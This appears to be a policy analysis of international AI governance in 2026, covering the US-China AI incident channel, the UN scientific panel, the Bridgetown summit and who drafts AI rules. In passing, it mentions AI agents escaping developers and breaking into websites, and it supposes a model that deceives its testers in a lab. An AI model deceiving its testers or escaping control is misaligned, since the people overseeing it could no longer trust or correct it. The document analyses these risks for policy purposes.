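The statements on AI from the Washington summit of 24 September were brief. The White House fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares with it, is almost identical but uses "AI" throughout instead of "SI". The White House said both leaders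 had agreed to use Trump's term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

Neither text defines "incident." Before the summit, Bessent said the two sides were discussing agents that behave uncontrollably and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48 (2026). The Greek site InfoCom (2026) noted that the White House had not given a starting date or specified what information each side would share.

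In early November Bessent still described the channel as a future plan. He said the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were about to meet again, would set up direct alerts for serious AI incidents and include sharing ways of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met there on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would make "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when they would apply.

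Bessent was more definite on television, saying the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This agreement is broader than the one from November 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons but appeared in both governments' written accounts. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from Shenzhen mentions the new agreement. The Chinese state agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

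| Agreement | Where it is recorded | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (September) | Both governments' statements | The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Both governments' statements | Neither side has said whether it is operating |
| Memorandum on crisis communication between the armed forces (September) | China's statement | Agreed in principle |
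| Human involvement in major military operations (November) | Bessent's interview | No written text |
| "Joint guardrails" on AI (November) | Trump's remarks to reporters | No details |

Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese report of 5 December, has the latest information on the channel's status. That day, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for a hotline on AI between the West and China. She feared that if a technical failure cut off essential services in several countries, governments might mistake it for an attack.

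The rivalry continued even as Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A rule further restricting China's access to advanced American chips took effect that day, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Bessent said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* doubt how much Trump can deliver after the Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Setting up a hotline does not require a vote in Congress, however.

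### Reporting incidents without a shared belief

The United States and China can want to hear about each other's AI accidents without agreeing on whether AI could kill everyone. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents into sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. Both have reason to fear a war that starts by mistake. The same fear was enough for the United States and the Soviet Union to promise in 1971 to warn each other of nuclear accidents.

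The message also has to be believable. Suppose agents working from American computers enter the control system of a Chinese power grid, and Beijing thinks an attack by the American military and a company's loss of control are equally likely. Washington calls to say it was an accident. An attacker would make the same call, so the call alone should leave Beijing's estimate of an attack at 50%. Now suppose Washington also sends instructions for finding and stopping every agent. If a government would send them in nine out of ten accidents but only one out of ten attacks, Beijing should lower its estimate to 10%. A useful channel therefore has to carry technical evidence, and both governments need engineers available who can interpret it.

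The US government can only report incidents it knows about, and the June break-in at the Australian government's website shows how long they can take to come to light. Under the accord, companies report problems to a committee of their own board. Congress has passed no law requiring them to tell the White House when their agents escape, and reports under California law go to a state office. Biden's order alone would not have solved this, but it would have given federal officials some idea of which models were in training. Chinese network operators must report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within hours. This helps when China is the victim, but much less when a Chinese model attacks someone abroad.

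A channel also fails if nobody answers. After the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* for making a habit of talking before anything goes wrong. The planned dialogue could build that habit if the same officials met regularly, even when they had little to report.

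The lack of a shared belief will matter most when the two sides decide what counts as an incident. An investor quoted in the same Straits Times article asks whether the word would cover a stolen model, a break-in using AI, or a market crash. All three do visible damage, so even a government that thinks extinction is a fantasy can want to know about them. But suppose a model deceives its testers inside an American laboratory, and the staff notice and shut it down. No one outside is harmed. Only someone who thinks such behaviour could lead to something far worse would want to tell a rival about it, and doing so would reveal how capable the model was. Trump has said he is not looking to "open it up" to China.

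The United States and China can probably share reports of accidents that cross a border, but they probably will not share reports of near misses, which would be more useful for preventing a catastrophe. The channel would also leave out third countries, so it would not have helped Australia if it had existed in June.

Limits on building dangerous systems would require much more agreement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In the earlier example of two racing states, a hotline would not change either side's reasons to race, though it might make some accidents less deadly.

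### What their absence costs the Call for Control

The United States and China, which did not sign the Call for Control, have about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity. The 20 countries that signed share the remaining roughly 10% with other non-signatories, including Britain, France, India and Japan.

This matters less than it seems for testing before release, because American companies want to sell in Europe, Canada and Australia, and those governments can require tests as a condition of sale. The European Commission can already fine the makers of frontier models wherever they are based. A company could withhold a model from those markets, but it would lose revenue.

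Market access gives the signatories no leverage over models that companies have not released. No European regulator could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face by threatening to keep a product out of Europe. Only American officials can require an inspection inside a laboratory in San Francisco, and only Chinese officials can do so in Beijing or Hangzhou. The absence of both governments therefore most weakens the Call's most ambitious request, for an institution that could verify what developers do. Without them, such a body could usefully write standards and collect reports from victims, but it could not enter the places where the most capable models are.

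Treaties have sometimes worked without the great powers, but the signatories of the Call for Control cannot stop much of the development of frontier models by themselves. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, yet the legal trade in those mines almost stopped. More than fifty countries had made landmines, so those that joined the ban could end much of the production themselves.

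The United States and China could fill part of the gap by working together. Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing models before release is a small step toward this, and "joint guardrails" might become a larger one. But if the two governments inspected only each other, they would have no obligation to tell other countries, such as Kenya, Norway or Singapore, what they found.

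## Who has a seat where the rules are written

Governments outside the talks between Washington and Beijing can seek influence elsewhere. Rules for frontier AI come about in four main ways, and different people write the first draft in each.

| Route | Who drafts | Who belongs | What it produces | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks that later become law | Company staff, then legislators | Developers of frontier models | Danger thresholds, tests and safeguards | Yes, for developers that laws in California, New York (from January 2027) and the EU cover |
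| International network of AI safety institutes | Government testers | Ten founding members, one of them African | Joint tests and shared methods | No |
| Statements by groups of governments | Officials of the sponsoring governments, sometimes with companies | Whoever signs | Declarations | No |
| United Nations | Experts write the scientific reports; member states negotiate resolutions | All 193 member states | An annual report, an annual conference and proposals | Not so far |

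The binding rules began as documents that a few companies wrote about themselves, and the process open to every country has produced none. The UN Security Council could bind every state, but so far it has done no more about the dangers of AI than hold meetings.

Critics of the extinction warning suspect that it influences who gets a seat at talks on AI rules. If the danger comes from the most capable models, the host will invite the countries that build or test them, and a government worried mainly about jobs or languages will seem to have little to contribute.

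### Company frameworks

A draft becomes a binding rule fastest when it starts inside a company. By the Seoul summit of May 2024, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written down how dangerous a model would have to be for their company to hold it back. California has since given such frameworks legal force, but each company still sets its own danger threshold. According to The Korea Times, nine of the twelve leading companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but there is no common benchmark. Two companies could therefore get the same test result and make opposite decisions about releasing a model.

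More people had a say in Europe, where independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice and about a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups could take part. But people in Brussels, Sacramento and Nairobi may all use the same model, and Kenyans don't vote for the European or Californian legislators who decide what its developer must disclose.

African legislators have started writing their own AI laws, and Kenya and Nigeria both had bills before parliament when Okolo and Raji wrote. The Nigerian bill required risk assessments but did not classify AI systems by risk, and critics said the Kenyan bill's enforcement was weak. Even a well-drafted Kenyan law would be hard to enforce against a San Francisco lab, which could give up its Kenyan customers and lose little revenue.

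### The institutes' network

National AI safety institutes influence rules indirectly, by working out how to test models. Their international network began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only African member, and no Latin American country was a member. Nor were China and India, where more than a third of the world's people live.

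The network's members make no rules, but they test models together and compare results. In 2025 Singapore led a testing exercise in ten languages, including Kiswahili. Kenya's membership probably helped get Kiswahili included, though the testers also covered Telugu without an Indian member. A method that becomes standard practice can influence governments that had no part in designing it. The signatories of the Paris Call, for instance, have promised a common way of evaluating models, and the network's methods are the obvious ones to borrow.

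### Statements by groups of governments

A joint statement is quick to produce because a few governments write it and the others only decide whether to sign. Finland and Norway published their Call for Control in September with the support of 20 countries. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Macron's Paris Call grew from 6 governments to 17 states in eleven days. The governments that joined late added their support to the texts but had no chance to change them.

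In 2024 the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by Guterres, looked at seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 AI principles and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Only the G7 members had taken part in all seven, while 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, had taken part in none. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) puts the number of countries left out at "fully a hundred". Chesterman was principal researcher for the advisory body, so the difference is probably rounding.

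The number of forums makes it harder for developing countries to take part. Danish (2026), in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, argues that overlapping meetings with contradictory approaches have pushed these countries' priorities aside. He works for the South Centre, a think tank that developing countries' governments set up. The United States can send a specialist to every meeting, but one official in a small foreign ministry may have to cover AI, trade and climate change.

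### The UN's scientific panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Guterres proposed 40 members, and the Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and 2 abstentions. The members serve for three years and speak for themselves, not for their governments. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

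The panel's job is to assess existing research. Its members are to record where scientists disagree and to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", according to the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. Some commentators compare the panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports gave negotiators a common account of the science. Governments have accepted most of those reports and still struggle to cut emissions, which suggests that a scientific panel can do little alone.

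The preliminary report of July 2026 covers far more than extinction. It warns of harm to users' mental health, destructive uses, effects on society and the environment, and difficulties in controlling the technology, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). According to The Next Web (2026), it counts more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines, and finds that hardly anyone has tested whether they work. It also finds that the companies building AI still run many of the safety assessments, and that poorer nations may be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on.

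Officials in a country without its own testers can at least read the panel's assessment instead of relying on a company's. Danish wants the panel to do more for such countries. He asks it to estimate how much value AI companies extract from developing countries' data, to find out whether the economic gains come from replacing workers, and to map which forums leave out the Global South. The panel's forty part-time experts could hardly do all of that well and also track how the newest models behave.

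Just before the Bridgetown summit in November, the panel released a thematic brief on building AI capacity. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a country can benefit from AI without developing frontier models, and applications for specific tasks in health and agriculture already have documented benefits. But models perform much worse in many languages, and people can bypass their safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. The panel recommends tests that native speakers help to write.

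The language finding connects inclusion and safety, which diplomats usually discuss separately. Better tests in a Caribbean creole would help its speakers and everyone else, because a criminal in Berlin could use the same gap in the safeguards. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) says that more than 1,000 languages already have the foundations for improvement.

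### The Geneva dialogue

The panel presents its work to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual conference that the General Assembly set up at the same time as the panel. Governments, companies, academics and campaigners attended the first one in Geneva in July 2026, which the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired. The second is due in New York in May 2027, according to UN India's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

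Extinction was at most a small part of the agenda. Guterres told the opening session that developers were running an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent". His priorities were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2026). The president of the General Assembly spoke about sexual deepfakes. Bengio says in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (Global Issues, 2026) that science cannot yet guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. In the same article, the Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, says developing countries fear falling so far behind that they never catch up.

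Guterres later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That cannot be literally true, since the whole General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024 without a vote, so he presumably meant international meetings devoted to AI. If so, his figure is close to the advisory body's 118. The two counts use different definitions, but together they suggest that the Paris and New Delhi summits did little to reduce the number of countries left out of these meetings.

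Attending a conference is different from shaping a rule, but some newcomers did bring proposals. Costa Rica's delegate suggested four things governments could finish before the 2027 meeting: shared terms, comparable categories of risk, incident reports that other countries can use, and tests in many languages. These are modest technical tasks, and the American and Chinese governments would need much the same things to make their own incident channel work.

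### Bridgetown

Barbados has about 280,000 people and no frontier AI company. On 23 November 2026 it hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety with the UN. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the podcast host Goldberg that the organisers called the summit because AI models had hacked into websites and acted against people's goals. He expected about 150 participants, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts, while others put the number above 250. The organisers left military uses of AI off the agenda and planned no negotiated text.

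Guterres used the summit to ask member states for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework within a year. According to allAfrica, it would include:

- shared safety measures;
- common approaches to testing;
- standards and safeguards;
- basic transparency requirements;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
- support so that every country can put these into practice.

Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. A rule on near misses would probably go further than the reporting channel that Trump and Xi agreed on.

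The proposal is much weaker than the institution that the Call for Control had asked states to explore. Gill said, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and described a framework that countries could use to build their own safety arrangements. Guterres spoke of compatible national approaches without a single model. This makes the proposal easier for Washington to accept, because Kratsios had said that each country should make its own rules. But "independent oversight" means little if each government can decide how much to allow.

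The hosts issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, businesses, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also called for support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control. They proposed that neighbouring countries share AI chips so that each has a basic level of computing power. Berliner Zeitung described the Call to Action as a political appeal with no firm promises of money, and found no sign that Washington or Beijing had committed to it.

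It also reports that the hosts want initial pledges of about $3 billion for a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, and that the text names no donors. Guterres had announced the same target in New Delhi in February, calling it less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN India. If the fund raised all the money and shared it equally among the 118 countries in the advisory body's count, each would get about $25 million, roughly a fifth of what Britain set aside in 2023 for its frontier AI taskforce. The money would buy more if neighbouring countries pooled it, as the participants proposed for chips.

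Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made the most concrete demand. A questioner asked whether an AI laboratory should have to pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both. She argued that buyers should be able to tell the seller "that's it. No more", and that this had to be a condition of the sale.

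An off-switch would be easy to arrange for some emergencies. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block every user in a country within minutes. This would protect Barbados if a model started giving dangerous advice in its hospitals, although it would also cut off the doctors who found the model useful. The switch would do little in the case of the hacked bank, or against a system that had escaped its developer, because an agent running on computers abroad can attack whether or not Barbados is a customer. It also could not recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

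Barbados would also have trouble getting such a clause, since a company could lose the entire Barbadian market with little effect on its business. In a video message, Macron suggested making the principles of his Paris Call a condition of market access, a more serious threat when it comes from the EU, which has 450 million people. In Jamaica Information Service's *Caribbean Countries Encouraged to Pursue Coordinated Approach to Governance of AI* (2026), the Jamaican minister Andrew Wheatley says that one position from CARICOM, the Caribbean's regional bloc, would carry more weight than 15 states speaking separately.

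### Comparing safety forums with others

If talk of extreme danger keeps countries out, forums on safety should have fewer members from poorer regions than forums on inclusion and development. Africa is a good test because more than a quarter of the UN's members are African and none of them has a frontier AI company.

| Forum | Main subject | Countries | African countries | African share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
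| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Safety | 28 | 3 | 11% |
| Institutes' network at its founding, 2024 | Safety | 9, plus the EU | 1 | 11% |
| Call for Control at its launch, 2026 | Safety | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Paris Call at its launch, 2026 | Safety | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | Inclusion and growth | 58 | 7 | 12% |
| UN capacity-building network, first countries to nominate institutions | Inclusion | 14 | 6 | 43% |
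| UN General Assembly | Everything | 193 | 54 | 28% |

The safety forums have few African members. But removing almost all mention of catastrophe from the text of the 2025 Paris summit hardly improved African representation. Paris attracted twice as many signatories as Bletchley, but many of the additional ones were European, and Europe's share of the signatories rose from about a third to more than half.

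The advisory body's count gives the suspicion even less support. Only two of the seven initiatives it counts, the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, came from the safety summits. The OECD and the G20 had published their principles in 2019, four years before the extinction statement, and Egypt and South Africa were the only African countries to back either set. Okolo and Raji complain that the OECD principles gained influence without most of the countries they call the Global Majority. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed both safety declarations but had joined none of the other five initiatives, so without the safety summits more than 118 countries would have been left out.

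The UN's capacity-building network, which connects institutions that teach people to build and use AI, is the clear exception. Kenya and Saudi Arabia pressed for it. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* lists the first 14 countries to nominate institutions. Six are African: Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. The other eight are Brazil, Trinidad and Tobago, Slovakia, Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan, India, China and Vietnam. No G7 member is on the list, and China is the only listed country with frontier laboratories. The network has since grown to 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM (2026).

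These 14 countries could share a great deal about training engineers, but any limit they agreed on frontier models would have no effect in California. A forum on inclusion can therefore be as narrow as one on safety, with different people missing. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 came closest to bringing everyone together, with more than 80 countries and organisations, including the governments of the United States, Britain and China. It did so with a text that named no danger and relied on voluntary schemes.

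These comparisons are crude because they count signatures, and a country that signs may have had no part in the drafting. They also cover few forums, and the hosts' diplomatic ties influenced every guest list. A stricter test would look at which delegations changed the wording, but governments rarely publish drafts.

### The rival explanation: technical capacity

Some countries may be missing from safety forums because they cannot do what the forums require. Gill, citing the World Bank's World Development Report 2026, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams, which deal with problems such as computer break-ins, while low-income countries have six. About 25 countries count as low-income, so at least three-quarters of them have no team. High-income countries have about twice as many people, but that explains little of a gap of more than 80 to 1.

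A government without such a team may not notice that an AI agent has entered its systems, and so may not report it. eTrade for all reported that Urvashi Aneja, founder of an Indian research studio, told a meeting that the lack of oversight capacity was "one of the least-discussed AI divides". Talent also moves away. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of leading AI researchers migrate, often to the countries that already dominate the field.

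Diplomatic ties, however, seem to have mattered more than capacity in deciding who joined the institutes' network. Australia and Kenya joined before either had a safety institute. China, which has both frontier companies and specialists who test their models, was not a founding member, and neither was India, which has a large software industry. The founders were all allies or close partners of the United States, which had recently named Kenya a major non-NATO ally. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the China-based World Internet Conference, says that the United States promoted the network's creation.

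The capacity to test models matters more once a country has a seat. Suppose delegates are discussing whether a model that passes a certain test is safe enough to release. A country with its own testers can rerun the test and object, while others have to trust someone else's result. Membership can also build capacity, since people learn to test models by working with experienced testers. A country that stays out because it lacks the skill then has fewer chances to acquire it.

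Some governments may have decided that their money is better spent elsewhere. Iluobe and Selvan consider the idea that AI safety is a luxury that countries attend to once they have enough clinics and electricity. They grant that it has some merit but reject it as a full explanation. Disinformation and the misuse of surveillance are already harming Africans. They also argue that the choice is not entirely the governments' own, because large technology companies influence officials' priorities, and optimism about AI helps those companies' sales.

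### How the warnings widened the discussion

In late 2026 the warnings helped to bring in the poorer countries that critics had expected them to shut out. Gill counted 135 countries that raised AI in their General Assembly speeches in September, up from about 50 a year earlier and three in 2017. The Center on International Cooperation, using a different method, had counted 128. Both figures are far above the number of countries that had signed any safety declaration.

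The UN created its panel and the Geneva dialogue before the September warnings, so the warnings did not prompt either. They may have helped prompt the Bridgetown summit. On 16 September, days after Amodei's call to slow down, a journalist asked Guterres whether the coming General Assembly was the perfect occasion for an AI summit. He said there was no time to prepare one, but that a serious summit would make sense at the right moment, with "everybody on board", according to the Jamaica Gleaner. Ten weeks later, he co-hosted the summit in Barbados.

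The UN chief argued that when the people building AI say its risks could be profound, the world has a responsibility to take them seriously. In Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*, a Kenyan report, he also insisted that poorer countries must help shape the decisions, reasoning that a danger to everyone gives everyone a right to be heard. Critics had expected the opposite conclusion, that a danger from a few laboratories is a matter for the few governments able to inspect them.

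The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian had already made a similar case. Its article *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) begins with Amodei's warning and calls the apocalyptic claims unproven, but argues that African countries have every reason to insist on a strong role for the UN. They mostly buy frontier models rather than build them, and may suffer more than their share of the fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs. The article uses the warning to draw attention to these harms, which could happen even if the warning is wrong.

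The way a forum admits people probably explains more of this than the words it uses. A host drawing up a guest list for a meeting on dangerous models tends to think of the governments that build or test those models, or of its friends. At the UN every country already has a seat, so a frightening warning gives more countries a reason to speak. The break-ins, which Gill named as the background to Bridgetown, also helped.

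More countries spoke, but few drafted any text. The UN and Barbados issued the Call to Action in Bridgetown without a negotiation, and nobody has yet settled who will write the framework that Guterres wants by November 2027. He leaves office at the end of December, and Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that he plans to advise his successor to pay particular attention to controlling AI. Chesterman doubts that such efforts succeed without power behind them. When governments discussed global AI institutions at the UN in 2024, he writes, there was no appetite for anything ambitious "and even less money". He notes that private companies make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI, while states keep strong powers over markets and the companies themselves.

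A wider discussion may also leave less time for extinction risk. Gill stressed before the summit that AI's risks "do not arise only at the frontier", and one of the two roundtables in Bridgetown dealt with access, inclusion and languages. A framework that all 193 members can accept will probably devote more space to matters such as testing chatbots in Haitian Creole than to systems that escape their developers' control.
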